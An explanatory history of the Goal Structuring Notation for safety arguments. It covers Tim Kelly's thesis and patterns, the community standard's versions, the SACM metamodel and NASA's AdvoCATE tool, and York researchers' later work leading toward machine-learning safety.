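# Tim Kelly's influence: how the Goal Structuring Notation spread through a standard, software tools, York researchers and industry

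## Kelly's notation and the standard written by its users

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way to diagram the argument that a system is safe. Researchers at the University of York devised it in the early 1990s. Tim Kelly, who joined them as a research student in 1994 and later became a professor there, gave it a settled definition and a method in his doctoral thesis. Safety engineers have since used GSN for military aircraft, railways, air traffic control and medical devices, and a group of its users has turned it into a free public standard.

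### Safety cases and the trouble with prose

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. An assurance case is the same kind of argument about any property, such as safety, security or reliability.

Before regulators asked for safety cases, they laid down detailed codes, and an operator who complied could claim to be safe. In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) links the change in Europe to accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988. Safety standards existed in both industries, but the designers and operators had not shown that they had thought safety through. New rules made them responsible for presenting the safety argument.

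Kelly explains two words in his definition of a safety case. He asks that a system be "acceptably" safe because absolute safety is unattainable. The argument needs a "context" because almost anything is dangerous in the wrong place, and his example is a house brick. He then divides a safety case into requirements, evidence, and the argument that connects them. In the cases he had reviewed, engineers often neglected the argument. They supplied hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams that work back from a failure to its possible causes) without explaining what they proved.

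When engineers did write the argument down, they used ordinary text. Kelly reproduces a passage about hazards linked to warnings from a real industrial safety case. It refers the reader to a section of one document and a numbered hazard in another. It ends by stating that operating limits will be necessary while someone gathers more data on the size of the problem. It is hard to tell from this whether the hazard is under control.

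Wilson, Kelly and McDermid had described the same difficulty in *Safety Case Development* in 1995. They always had to annotate and cross-reference the industrial safety cases they studied before they could follow them. They often found a convincing argument, but only after doing this work. They were concerned about cost, and about flaws that might go unnoticed in the text or be introduced when somebody revised it, but they did not think that most safety cases were wrong.

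### How GSN works

GSN replaces the text with a diagram. The current definition is in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British body for people who work in system safety. The notation has six core elements.

| Element | Symbol | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, worded as a sentence that can be true or false |
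| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that splits a goal into smaller goals |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded box | The setting of a claim, or a definition it needs |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The author's reason for a goal or strategy |

Two kinds of arrow connect the elements. SupportedBy, with a solid head, runs from a goal down to a strategy, to smaller goals or to a solution. InContextOf, with a hollow head, runs sideways from a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. Loops are not allowed, since a goal must not end up supporting itself.

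An author who draws arrows from one goal to two goals below it asserts that the two, if true, are enough to establish the first. A strategy placed between them adds no claim of its own. SCSC compares it to the note "divide both sides by y" between two lines of algebra. A context or an assumption applies to everything below the point where it joins the diagram, while a justification applies only to the element it is attached to.

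A small example appears in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard* (2021), a set of slides on the changes in version 3. It concerns the software that controls the fuel in an aircraft engine. Without its contexts, the structure looks like this:

- **Goal:** the fuel control software is acceptably safe to operate within the engine system.
  - **Goal:** the software's contribution to engine hazards is acceptable.
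    - **Strategy:** argue over each hazard to which the software may contribute.
      - **Goal:** its contribution to *fuel starvation* is acceptably managed. A further strategy splits this into goals about fuel distribution, the fuel pump and the fuel cut-off valve.
      - **Goal:** its contribution to *fuel exhaustion* is acceptably managed. Here the goals beneath concern fuel monitoring and fuel jettison.

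The accompanying context elements refer to descriptions of the software, the engine system and its operating conditions. An assumption states that engineers have correctly identified all the system's hazards.

The example is incomplete and contains no evidence. Suppose the engineers had a test report showing that the software never closes the cut-off valve without a command. They would write that result as a goal under the one about the valve, and end the branch with a solution citing the relevant section of the report.

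A reviewer can now ask narrow questions, such as whether the pump, the valve and the distribution of fuel are really the only ways this software could starve an engine. For each hazard, the example includes a separate goal claiming that the list of contributions is complete and correct, and the reviewer can challenge that claim. If somebody discovers a third hazard, the assumption is false and the two branches no longer cover all the engine's hazards.

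### What York had before Kelly, and what he added

Kelly was neither the only inventor of GSN nor the first. The fullest account of its origins is *The Goal Structuring Notation*, which the University of York submitted to Britain's 2014 assessment of research. York had an obvious interest in presenting its work in a good light, but its account of the origins agrees with the one in the standard.

The work began in two publicly funded projects, ASAM and ASAM-II, named after "A Safety Argument Manager", the software that the researchers were building. At first they applied the ideas of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin directly. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin had analysed everyday arguments into a claim, the facts behind it and the warrant that justifies the step from the facts to the claim. But industrial users wanted to show their reasoning at several levels of detail, so the researchers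 combined Toulmin's ideas with goal-based requirements engineering, in particular KAOS, a method that breaks down the goals of a planned system into smaller ones. Partners including Rolls-Royce, British Aerospace and Lloyd's Register tried out the result.

John McDermid, York's professor of software engineering, published on the approach in 1994, the year Kelly arrived. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid already called it a "goal structuring notation" in their 1995 paper, but that notation differed from the later one. A goal was a requirement, target or constraint, and the top goal in their example was an instruction to provide a safe computer-aided braking system for cars. In the papers Kelly and McDermid wrote a few years later, goals are statements such as "Control System is Safe", which evidence can support or contradict. The 1995 notation also had separate elements for models, constraints and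 criteria. Version 3 of the standard discourages these on the grounds that a well-worded context can serve the same purpose.

These early papers lacked an authoritative definition of the notation, according to the University of York, and the first industrial users, including Rolls-Royce, applied it inconsistently. Kelly's thesis, *Arguing Safety*, dealt with this by fixing the meaning of the symbols and giving users a procedure for building an argument. Sources date the thesis to 1998 or 1999, and SCSC's *Library*, a list of papers on GSN, records it as York report 99/05. The date "1988" in the opening declaration of versions 2 and 3 of the standard is a misprint, since Kelly was not yet at York then and version 3's own list of references gives 1998.

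The procedure is known as the six-step method. Applied to the fuel control software, it runs as follows.

1. **Identify the goals.** The author writes down the top claim, at the level that matters to the reader. "The software is acceptably safe" is a proper top goal. "The valve has an interlock" would jump ahead to one of the means.
2. **Define the basis of the goals.** The author adds contexts for terms the reader may not share, such as which engine and which operating conditions. "Safe" can stay undefined at the top, because the rest of the argument spells out what it means.
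3. **Identify the strategy.** The author asks what would convince a reader that the goal is true, and here settles on going through the hazards one by one.
4. **Define the basis of the strategy.** An argument over "each hazard" needs a list of hazards. Assumptions and justifications go in here too.
5. **Elaborate the strategy.** The author writes the new goals that follow from it, one for starvation and one for exhaustion, and returns to step 1 for each.
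6. **Identify the solution.** When a goal is so specific that evidence can support it directly, the author cites the evidence and that branch is finished.

The evidence often turns out to be missing or too weak. SCSC advises authors to look for more. If they can't find enough, it advises them to reduce the claim to what the evidence supports, then work back up the diagram and check every claim that relied on the stronger version. The top claim may become weaker as a result.

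### Patterns, changes and modules

Kelly published his other additions in papers and reports around the thesis, mostly with colleagues. One of these, the argument pattern, dates from 1997 and is a reusable GSN argument with blanks for the details of a particular system. Engineers were already reusing arguments by copying text from old safety cases, and *Safety Case Patterns* (1998), by Kelly and McDermid, lists problems with this. The new system's context may differ from the old one's, so that a critical assumption no longer holds. If an argument turns out to be faulty, nobody knows where else it has been pasted.

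Kelly and McDermid took their remedy from software design, where programmers were publishing "design patterns", an idea borrowed from the architect Christopher Alexander. They added symbols to GSN for blanks, options and repetition. They also insisted that each pattern include, along with its diagram, a written description of its purpose and, above all, of where it does not apply.

Their worked example, with Kelly as its named author, is a pattern for the British principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). It sorts a system's hazards into three classes. If a risk is intolerable, the engineers must show that they have eliminated the hazard or reduced the risk to a lower class, whose requirements it must then meet. If a risk is tolerable, they must show that the hazard comes with some benefit, that they have taken measures against it, and that reducing the risk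 further would cost out of proportion to the gain. They must show that the remaining risks are negligible. The notes warn that the argument will miss some hazards if the three definitions leave a gap between them.

A safety case also has to stay true as the system and its surroundings change. The 1995 paper suggested following the links in a goal structure to find what a change affects. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (1999), turned this into a process with a damage phase and a recovery phase. The engineer first expresses a change as a challenge to particular elements, marks them with a cross, and follows the links to every claim that depends on them. The engineer then repairs the argument, but a repair may damage other parts of it and start another round.

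One of Kelly and McDermid's examples is a buzzer that sounds in the cab when a train passes a signal at danger. The safety argument assumes that drivers heed it. If it sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex, which makes the assumption false even though the train itself has not changed. The diagram does not show this change in behaviour. Somebody has to notice it first, which Kelly and McDermid concede can be extremely difficult.

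Modules were the last addition to GSN. In 2000 the defence companies QinetiQ and BAE Systems asked York to extend the notation for aircraft whose functions share computers. A single safety case for such an aircraft would need revision whenever one part changed. In 2001 Kelly wrote a report for QinetiQ on building a safety case from separate modules, each a self-contained part of the argument that other parts can refer to through a declared interface. He developed the idea further with his York colleague Iain Bate.

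### From a user club to a standard

By then GSN had many users, but their only common rulebook was a thesis. York staff founded a GSN User Club in 2006, and by 2013 people from 52 companies had attended its 18 meetings. Work on a standard started in 2007, and a draft went out for comment in May 2010. *GSN Community Standard Version 1* followed in November 2011. Origin Consulting, a company based in York, held the copyright on behalf of the contributors.

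That first version names 25 individuals and 16 organisations. Kelly is listed with no special rank, alongside York colleagues such as Richard Hawkins and Ibrahim Habli, who later applied the method to machine learning. Most of the organisations are companies, including BAE Systems, Thales and General Dynamics UK, but the Ministry of Defence also took part. So did Adelard, the consultancy that developed Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), the other main notation for safety arguments. Adelard sold software for drawing GSN, so it had a commercial reason to want a stable definition.

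SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 2* (2018) records that the review group stalled in 2014. In 2017 it merged into a new working group on assurance cases at the Safety-Critical Systems Club, which decided to publish the corrections members had already agreed. Version 2, published in January 2018, is therefore version 1 with those corrections. The harder work on modules had to wait until version 3, published in May 2021 with four more names on the list of individuals.

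Volunteers still maintain the standard, and its licence lets anyone copy and adapt it. According to SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation*, their group includes practitioners, academics and software vendors, and has a link to the body behind SACM, a standard data model for assurance cases. Jane Fenn of BAE Systems chairs the parent group.

Two parts of the standard's guidance are still Kelly's own work, and he keeps the rights to them: the six-step method from his thesis and a procedure for reviewing arguments from a 2007 workshop paper. The reviewer identifies the argument, checks its form, checks whether enough of the reasoning is written down, and finally challenges it with contrary evidence or a fact that breaks the inference. For example, the inference that a car doing 80 mph is breaking the speed limit fails if the car is on a private road. The binding definition of the symbols builds on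 Kelly's work but no longer carries any individual's name.

### What version 3 added

Each of the main additions in version 3 answers a practical difficulty.

Pattern templates now let an author draw a recurring fragment of argument once, with blanks, and put the details in a table. Without them, an author may have to draw the same fragment for dozens of hazards in a large system, which fills pages without telling the reader anything new. The fuel control example comes from such a template, and another row of its table covers brake control software, with hazards such as a runway overrun.

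Version 1 had symbols for modules but did not define precisely which parts of a module are visible to other modules. Version 3 defines a module's interface as the claims it offers, the claims for which it needs support, and the context of both. The rest can stay hidden, so a supplier can contribute to a customer's safety case without revealing its designs. A contract matches a claim that needs support in one module with a claim offered by another, and their contexts must agree. If a goal must hold seven days a week and the supporting module covers only Monday to Friday, the contract fails even if the weekday evidence is good.

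Assurance claim points (ACPs) separate the argument that a system is safe from the argument for having confidence in that reasoning. An ACP is a small black square on a link or element, with a label that leads to the confidence argument. SCSC illustrates this with an imaginary insulin pump. One ACP, on the pump's design documents, leads to reasons for trusting them, including the absence of known faults in the word processor. Another, on the link between the documents and the safety claim, concerns whether the documents describe the pump in use, since a patient might have altered it.

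The last addition is a notation for disagreement. A dashed arrow shows that a goal or solution challenges some part of the argument, and a cross marks a part that a challenge has defeated. For example, an incident report could challenge the goal about the fuel cut-off valve, and other evidence could challenge the report. The slides on version 3 connect this notation to criticism of bias in safety cases by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod Review, an official inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in 2006. The cross looks just like the one in Kelly and McDermid's 1999 paper, but version 3 does not cite that paper, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

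SCSC gives no mechanical rule for how a defeat affects the rest of the argument. If one of three supporting goals is defeated, the claim above may still hold with weaker support, or it may be defeated too. Experts have to decide, and SCSC suggests that they record their reasons.

All three versions need readers of this kind, because a neat diagram can contain a bad argument. Version 1 states, "The use of GSN itself does not establish the truth of that argument." Version 3 keeps the sentence and adds that authors and approvers should examine every goal structure critically to remove bias. This is a recommendation, so an author can follow every binding rule of the notation without drawing a single challenge.

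Version 3 also has two problems that SCSC promised to fix in the next version. Its guidance does not clearly explain how the new features work together, and it uses "rebuttal" and "undercutting" in one sense in the section on review and in another in the section on challenges. The group's page, SCSC's *Assurance Cases Working Group (ACWG)*, invites new members and lists upkeep of the standard among the group's tasks, but it does not mention a version 4.

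## A shared data model and the tools that automate GSN

The community standard defines what GSN's symbols mean to a human reader, but software needs more than that to check an argument. In an ordinary drawing program, the goal about the fuel cut-off valve is just a rectangle containing text, and the arrow below it is a line that ends near a circle. The program can print the diagram, but it can't list the claims that still lack evidence or warn an engineer who has drawn a loop. Somebody has to look for these problems by eye, in arguments that may have hundreds of elements.

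A metamodel is a formal description of which elements a model may contain and how they may connect. Software that uses one can record that an element is a goal, reject a forbidden link and fill in a pattern from a table. It can also pass the argument to another program, provided both use the same metamodel or somebody has written a translation between their metamodels.

### From two metamodels to one

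The Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that writes standards for the computer industry, first developed two metamodels. According to OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel (SACM)* (2018), one was the Argumentation Metamodel, for claims and reasoning, and the other was for evidence. OMG finished both in mid-2010, then put them in a single container without changing either very much and called the result SACM. Version 1.0 came out in January 2013.

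A revision group set out to merge the two halves properly. One of its stated goals was to support GSN better, because practitioners around the world already used it. The group's 2013 draft changed too much for a minor update, so OMG published a modest version 1.1 in 2015 and saved the redesign for version 2.0, published in March 2018. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), the standard's web page, lists version 2.3, from October 2023, as the latest formal version. A beta of version 2.4 followed in September 2026, but anyone who claims compliance still has to follow 2.3.

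People behind both GSN and the rival CAE notation helped to shape the model. The University of York has taken part since 2010 and is still listed as a contributor. Adelard, the home of CAE, was among the organisations that submitted version 2.0, but is no longer listed.

As with GSN, OMG warns that representing an argument in SACM does not make it valid.

### Translating GSN into SACM

SCSC's *Relationship of GSN to SACM* contains the official translation and a script that carries it out. Much of the translation is just renaming.

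| GSN | SACM |
|---|---|
| Goal | Claim |
| Goal that still needs developing | Claim marked "needs support" |
| Assumption | Claim marked "assumed" |
| Justification | Claim marked "axiomatic", which needs no further support |
| Solution | Artifact reference, which points to a record of the evidence |
| Context | Axiomatic claim or artifact reference |
| Strategy | Reasoning attached to an inference |
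| SupportedBy | Inference from claims, or a link from evidence |
| InContextOf | Context link |
| Module | Argument package |
| Contract between modules | Binding between argument packages |

GSN uses the same rounded box for two kinds of context. Some contexts explain a term or a setting in words, while others point to a document, such as the description of an engine. A human reader sees the difference at once, but software needs separate element types to determine whether there is a document to fetch. The shared data model therefore represents an explanatory context as a claim and one that points to a document as an artifact reference.

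SACM also reverses the direction of GSN's arrows, which run from a goal down to its support. A SACM inference runs from the supporting claims up to the conclusion, but the argument is the same.

Strategies take more work because GSN represents a strategy as a box with arrows going in and out, whereas SACM attaches the reasoning to the inference itself. The script finds the goals above and below the strategy, creates one inference from the lower goals to the upper one, and attaches the strategy's text to that inference.

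Part of the fuel control example would come out like this:

- **Claim 1:** the software's contribution to engine hazards is acceptable.
- **Claim 2:** its contribution to fuel starvation is acceptably managed.
- **Claim 3:** its contribution to fuel exhaustion is acceptably managed.
- **Inference:** from claims 2 and 3 to claim 1, with the attached reasoning "argue over each hazard to which the software may contribute".

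The three GSN arrows become a single inference, and the assumption that engineers have identified all the hazards becomes a fourth claim, marked "assumed". If there were a test report on the cut-off valve, the GSN solution citing it would become an artifact reference. The record behind that reference could also state who ran the test and which technique they used, which GSN has no symbols for.

The published script has a few small errors. One rule turns an explanatory context into a claim but omits the "axiomatic" mark that the accompanying text requires. Another uses an undefined variable, so it should fail on any context that points to a document and is visible to other modules. Both are easy to fix, but people who exchanged many modular arguments this way would probably have noticed them.

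### What SACM adds, and who uses it

Kelly was a co-author of the most detailed explanation of the standard. Wei, Kelly and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, list seven features that SACM adds to GSN or improves on:

- finer control over which parts of a module others can see
- text in several languages, including formal ones that a computer can reason about
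- a controlled vocabulary
- claims about how far to trust other parts of the argument
- counter-arguments
- links from evidence to the actual files
- rules for filling in patterns automatically

The vocabulary lets the author of the claim "Hazard H1 is sufficiently mitigated" tie "H1" to its entry in the hazard log, the engineers' running list of hazards, and add a query that fetches the entry. In GSN, "H1" is just text. The links to files work in a similar way, so software could trace a changed test result to the claims that rely on it.

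This comparison predates version 3 of the GSN standard. That version added assurance claim points and a notation for challenges, so the gap is now smaller than it was in 2019.

SACM had no graphical symbols at the time, and Wei and colleagues called building a model without them tedious and error-prone. They advised engineers to draw the argument in GSN and translate it into SACM, and started work on an editor, ACME, for this purpose. OMG now includes a graphical notation in the standard.

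There is little evidence of serious use of SACM. In *Current and Necessary Insights into SACM* (2014), De la Vara reviewed 28 publications that had analysed, implemented or discussed it. Fifteen only mentioned a possible connection with their own results or suggested investigating one. Only one, a book on system security, gave a realistic and fairly detailed example. Twenty-two were about safety, and 12 of those involved people connected with OPENCOSS, a European research project that also helped fund the review. De la Vara could not establish whether industry was interested in SACM.

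That review is old and concerns a version that OMG has replaced. The later use that Wei and colleagues describe is in DEIS, another European research project, which built SACM into a data format for systems that connect to each other and adapt while running. Sensor data updates the models that serve as evidence, and an algorithm periodically checks whether the assurance case still holds. In a case study on the European Train Control System, the researchers joined the arguments for the onboard and trackside equipment, with each side disclosing only its top claim. But DEIS funded their paper, so this is use by the standard's own developers and is little evidence of demand elsewhere.

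Wei and colleagues found that five tools whose makers claimed to support SACM supported its first version: AdvoCATE, D-Case Editor, ASCE, Astah GSN and CertWare. Adelard claimed that ASCE supported version 2.0, but its published mapping still used the old elements. Each tool also had its own metamodel for GSN, so an argument might not transfer intact from one tool to another.

Sparx Systems, which sells modelling software, is one of the current contributors to the standard. This suggests some commercial interest, but it isn't evidence of how many real safety cases use the format.

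### AdvoCATE: GSN at NASA

The Assurance Case Automation Toolset (AdvoCATE), from NASA's Ames Research Center in California, is an example of people outside York taking up GSN and developing it further. Denney, Pai and Pohl (*AdvoCATE*, 2012) based it on version 1 of the GSN standard and designed its measurements with Kelly's procedure for reviewing arguments in mind. Denney and Pai had also co-written papers with Ibrahim Habli of York.

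Their first step was an extended metamodel for GSN. A safety case contains nodes and links, and each node has a type, an identifier and a description. The extension adds attributes that software can read. An engineer can tag a goal as a high-level requirement, tie it to a numbered hazard, or give it a risk with a likelihood and a severity. The tool colours nodes according to these tags and can count or select nodes by them.

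Denney and colleagues used the Argumentation Metamodel as a hub for exchange with other tools. AdvoCATE could import and export ASCE, CertWare and D-Case files. With a hub, ten formats need ten two-way translators, rather than the 45 needed to link every pair directly. Where a detail had no counterpart in AdvoCATE, the tool kept it as a labelled comment so that it could be restored later. Denney and colleagues chose not to preserve the positions of the boxes on the page.

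#### Grafting proofs into an argument

AdvoCATE can also build parts of an argument from the output of AutoCert, a program that proves properties of software. The engineer first tags a goal with the number of a formal requirement. AutoCert breaks the proof of that requirement into steps, and each step produces conditions that must hold for the code to be correct. AdvoCATE turns the conditions into goals, cites the proofs as evidence and records the prover as context. Functions from outside libraries become goals that may need testing or inspection instead. The tool attaches the resulting tree to the tagged goal.

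A conventional safety case would cite the proof as a single item of evidence. The longer version lets a reviewer see what the proof depends on. Denney and Pai, in *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2017), give the example of an autopilot's control of an aileron, a hinged surface on the wing. The engineer starts with a claim in English that the controller is correct and supplies a formal version of it. AdvoCATE adds a separate goal that the formal version captures the English one. AutoCert can't prove this goal, and if the two versions don't match, even a perfect proof of the formal version wouldn't support the English claim.

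#### Measuring progress

Denney and colleagues wanted to answer critics who said that safety cases contained nothing to measure. Their simplest metric is coverage, the fraction of claims that are developed, meaning that they end in evidence.

They applied it to part of the safety case for the Swift, an unmanned aircraft under development at Ames. The argument had 533 nodes, including 220 goals, 107 strategies and 65 items of evidence. The tool counted 157 of the 220 goals as developed, a coverage of 0.71.

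Changes in coverage can be misleading. If an engineer splits one of the undeveloped goals into five more precise ones, none of which has evidence yet, the total rises to 225 goals and coverage falls to about 0.70, although the argument is better thought out than before. If the engineer instead deletes 20 undeveloped goals, coverage rises to 157/200, or 0.79, but the aircraft is no safer.

Coverage also doesn't reveal missing claims. If the fuel control argument left out fuel exhaustion but had evidence for every goal about starvation, its coverage would still be a perfect 1.0. The metric doesn't measure the quality of the evidence either, so an irrelevant test report counts as much as a decisive one.

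Denney and colleagues accepted that metrics alone are not an assessment. They proposed a measure that uses the hazards found in the hazard analysis, but had not yet implemented it. The measure could reveal known hazards missing from the argument, but not hazards that the analysis itself had missed.

#### A mathematical definition

By the time of the 2017 paper the tool had a formal basis. Denney and Pai define an argument structure as a triple ⟨N, l, →⟩. N is the set of nodes. The labelling functions l give each node a type, a description, metadata and a status, and the relation → connects the nodes. The connections must form a forest, that is, one or more trees with no loops and no node that has two parents. There are five further rules:

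1. Every root is a goal.
2. Links start only from goals and strategies.
3. A goal can't link directly to another goal.
4. A strategy can't link directly to another strategy or to evidence.
5. Only goals and strategies can have the status "to be developed".

The third rule is stricter than the GSN standard, which lets one goal support another without a strategy in between. Denney and Pai wanted authors to explain why the smaller goals are enough. They admit that engineers often ignore this rule and often share one item of evidence between several goals, which a forest does not allow. The tool can therefore warn engineers in these cases and let them continue.

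The definition sets rules for the structure of an argument but almost none for the text in the boxes. An argument can pass all five rules even if its evidence is irrelevant to its goal, such as a weather report cited to support a goal about a fuel valve.

#### Filling in patterns from a table

Engineers had usually filled in Kelly's argument patterns by hand. AdvoCATE can do it from a table, and safety engineers already produce tables of hazards. One entry for the Swift concerns the loss of "Bank A" in its avionics. It gives electrical overload as a cause, wire sizing as the remedy, and a requirement that the wires can bear the rated load plus a safety margin. From this the tool generates a branch:

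- **Goal:** the hazard, loss of Bank A, is mitigated.
  - **Strategy:** argue over its causes and modes.
    - **Goal:** the cause, electrical overload, is managed.
      - **Strategy:** argue by the remedy, wire sizing.
        - **Goal:** the requirement on wire sizes holds.

An extra column in the table specifies where the tool should attach each new branch. A second pattern starts with the same kind of goal that ends the first, and continues from the requirement down to the evidence that engineers have met it.

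Colleagues at Ames used this method on a model of a twin-engine transport aircraft. They imported more than 500 requirements and produced an argument of well over 2,000 nodes, which would be tedious to draw by hand or to redraw after the requirements changed.

The method also makes it easier to trace copies of a faulty argument, which had worried Kelly and McDermid, because metadata can record which pattern a node came from. But the generated argument is only as complete as the table, so if the engineers overlooked a hazard, the tool will produce a well-structured argument that omits it.

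#### Folding, searching and checking

An argument with 2,000 nodes is hard to read, so Denney and Pai added hierarchy. An engineer can fold part of an argument into a single goal, strategy or item of evidence and open it again when needed. In the 2017 version, users could not yet combine this folding with GSN modules.

Readers can use queries to pick out the parts of an argument they care about. An engineer at Ames might ask for every goal that has a regulation as an attribute, along with everything below it. Denney and Pai ran this query on a part of the Swift argument about the aircraft's nose pitching down unexpectedly during landing. It returned two fragments, neither fully developed down to evidence. A related function lists any goals that don't eventually lead to evidence.

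They also used AdvoCATE for a system in which ground-based radar helps keep unmanned aircraft away from other traffic in a transit corridor. They divided the argument into modules for detecting other aircraft, avoiding them, dealing with hazards that the new system might create, and the phases of flight. The flight-phase module contained six arguments, from taxi and take-off to leaving the corridor on the way back.

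These are real aviation projects, and they show that the tool can handle large arguments. Denney and Pai also hypothesize that it saves work and prevents mistakes, but the projects don't establish that. A fair test would compare the hours spent and errors made on similar projects with and without the tool.

### Other tools

AdvoCATE is one of many GSN tools. Wei and colleagues cite a 2018 survey covering two decades of assurance case tools, 32 of which supported GSN. Most did not store the argument as a model that other software could work on.

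Denney and Pai describe York's own Safety Argument Manager as perhaps the first tool of its kind. York later offered a separate set of GSN shapes as an add-on for Microsoft's drawing program Visio. Denney and Pai thought Adelard's ASCE was possibly the most widely used commercial tool. It handles both GSN and CAE, pulls text from outside documents into the argument, and can later check whether the source has changed. This check helps with the kind of maintenance Kelly and McDermid had described, though an engineer still has to decide what the change means.

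Support for the notation varied considerably in their survey. TurboAC, aimed mainly at medical devices, had only goals, strategies and solutions, so users could not add a context or an assumption. SafeEd, a research tool, covered the core notation but not modules, and could translate an argument into formal logic and check it for contradictions. The Japanese D-Case Editor added a type of evidence that is connected to a running system and changes status when a measured value leaves its permitted range. NOR-STA, a web-based product, used its own argument format and could export the result as GSN.

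## The York researchers and their move into AI safety

While NASA and the toolmakers automated GSN, researchers at York, most of them in the High Integrity Systems Engineering group, extended the arguments that people write with it. The University of York's *Standardisation and Practice in Safety Critical Systems Engineering*, a submission to Britain's 2021 assessment of research, lists Kelly among its staff from January 1998 to June 2019. He then left for a post in the Church of England, according to Ran Wei's web page *Mentors*. York's main guides to AI safety, which his colleagues wrote using his notation, came out after he left.

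### Kelly's colleagues and students

John McDermid, the senior figure, had worked at York since 1987, seven years before Kelly arrived as a research student. Iain Bate, who developed modules with Kelly, came from the university's Real-Time Systems Group. His doctorate was on scheduling and timing, and the University of York's *Career summary* describes his aim as reducing the effort of certifying a system, the first time and after each change.

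Rob Weaver, Georgios Despotou, Richard Hawkins and Ibrahim Habli all wrote papers with Kelly, but they were not necessarily his students. In *Using Safety Contracts in the Development of Safety Critical Object-Oriented Systems* (2006), Hawkins thanks McDermid as his supervisor and Kelly as one of many colleagues. Habli first joined the staff in 2005 and now directs a doctoral training centre for safe AI.

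Kelly supervised Oleg Lisagor, whose thesis, *Failure Logic Modelling* (2010), unified a family of techniques for assessing safety from models of a system. He, Siyuan Ji and Jane Fenn also supervised Johnson (2021), who wrote about assuring safety and security together. Wei, lead author on the detailed SACM paper, names Kelly as one of the mentors who supervised him during his career.

### How strong is an argument?

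The evidence for a GSN goal usually makes it only probable, and the arrows don't show how probable. Weaver addressed this problem in his 2003 thesis, and *Combining Software Evidence*, which he wrote with Despotou and colleagues, summarised his answer two years later. The paper defines assurance as the degree of confidence that a claim is true, expressed in words or levels. Whoever writes the safety argument decides how much assurance the top goal needs, then works down the diagram to find how much each lower goal must supply. After gathering the evidence, they work back up to check that it is enough.

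The calculation depends on how the lower goals combine, and Weaver took two patterns for this from Govier's textbook on argument. In the fuel control example, the goals about starvation and exhaustion give *linked* support because each covers a different hazard, so the argument fails if either is missing. A test and a mathematical proof that both show the cut-off valve works would give *convergent* support, because the proof would still count if the test were in doubt. Weaver and colleagues advise authors not to mix the two patterns in one step, since readers then can't tell which goals are essential.

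They judge evidence by how people produced it, including the level of review, the tools and the competence of the staff. A test of the wrong version of the software provides no assurance, whatever its result. These judgements remain subjective, but the method makes them visible so that a reviewer can disagree with them.

Despotou studied systems that need several properties at once. These properties can conflict, as safety and availability often do in civil aviation, where grounding an aircraft keeps it safe but makes it unavailable to passengers. Despotou proposed a separate module for the argument that the trade-offs are reasonable. The modules on safety, security and performance all cite this module as context. York's later work on AI ethics has a similar module.

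### A catalogue of software patterns

Kelly's own argument patterns were useful fragments that did not connect, and none dealt specifically with software. Weaver designed a connected set of patterns for software. In *A Software Safety Argument Pattern Catalogue* (2013), Hawkins and Kelly criticised Weaver's set for concentrating on failures that engineers already knew about, dealing with the tracing of requirements at only one point, and being too rigid for new technologies. They also took ideas from Ye's catalogue for systems that include off-the-shelf software.

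Their top pattern, which names Hawkins as its author, starts from the claim that "{software Y} is acceptably safe to operate within {system Z}". The fuel control example in the GSN standard is almost a filled-in copy of it.

The patterns below it follow the software through successive levels of design. Suppose the software must never close the cut-off valve without a command. At each level the engineers argue three things:

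1. They have carried the requirement down correctly. In the software's overall design, it might become a rule that only one component, the command handler, may signal the valve.
2. They have dealt with any new dangers that this level introduces. If the handler stores commands in memory that another program can overwrite, the engineers need a further requirement to prevent that.
3. They have met each requirement, through evidence at this level, through the design at the next level down, or both.

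The argument then repeats one level lower. Engineers may assume the first point, but Hawkins and Kelly warn that this greatly weakens the argument, because a mistake in translation could leave them with perfect evidence for the wrong requirement.

Hawkins and Kelly report that case studies demonstrated the patterns' effectiveness. They and two York colleagues wrote the published account, which covers two case studies, so it is a demonstration by the patterns' designers rather than an independent trial.

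### Separating safety from confidence

Engineers also tended to put anything that might bear on safety into a single argument. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and two University of Virginia co-authors, John Knight and Patrick Graydon, proposed splitting it in two. The paper introduced assurance claim points (ACPs), which version 3 of the GSN standard later adopted along with the paper's insulin pump example.

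Under their rule, the safety argument may contain only claims about the system and how it controls its hazards, such as "The pump limits each dose." Training the testers doesn't change the pump, so "The testers were well trained" belongs in the confidence argument, attached by an ACP to the test evidence it supports.

ACPs mark three kinds of assertion: that lower claims are enough to establish a higher one, that a context is appropriate, and that evidence supports its claim. For each, the author gives reasons to believe the assertion, lists the gaps in knowledge, and explains why those gaps are tolerable. A gap may be tolerable because contrary evidence is unlikely to exist or because the rest of the argument hardly depends on the point. If a gap is not tolerable, the engineers can change the design, restrict how people use the system, add a new line of argument or collect more evidence.

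One ACP on the pump concerns the definition of a "commanded" dose, meaning one the patient has requested. Some pumps accept commands over Bluetooth, and the definition doesn't make clear whether a dose counts as commanded if an attacker sends the command. The safety argument might therefore not cover this danger.

Hawkins and colleagues admit that a large safety case may have too many assertions for each to get its own confidence argument. They suggest starting with those that matter most for reducing risk, but the author must then know in advance where the argument is most vulnerable. As evidence that the split helps, they cite their own "preliminary experience" of clearer and smaller safety arguments. Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson (2024) still use the same device in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments*, to link an argument about design to one about daily operation.

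### Machine learning and autonomous systems

As early as 2003, Kelly and Zeshan Kurd published safety criteria for artificial neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples. Such networks don't fit the software patterns well, because nobody writes their behaviour down as a design that engineers can follow from level to level. Another difficulty, according to the University of York, is that safety cases traditionally rely on engineers being able to assess the risks before a system enters service, but a system that learns may change afterwards.

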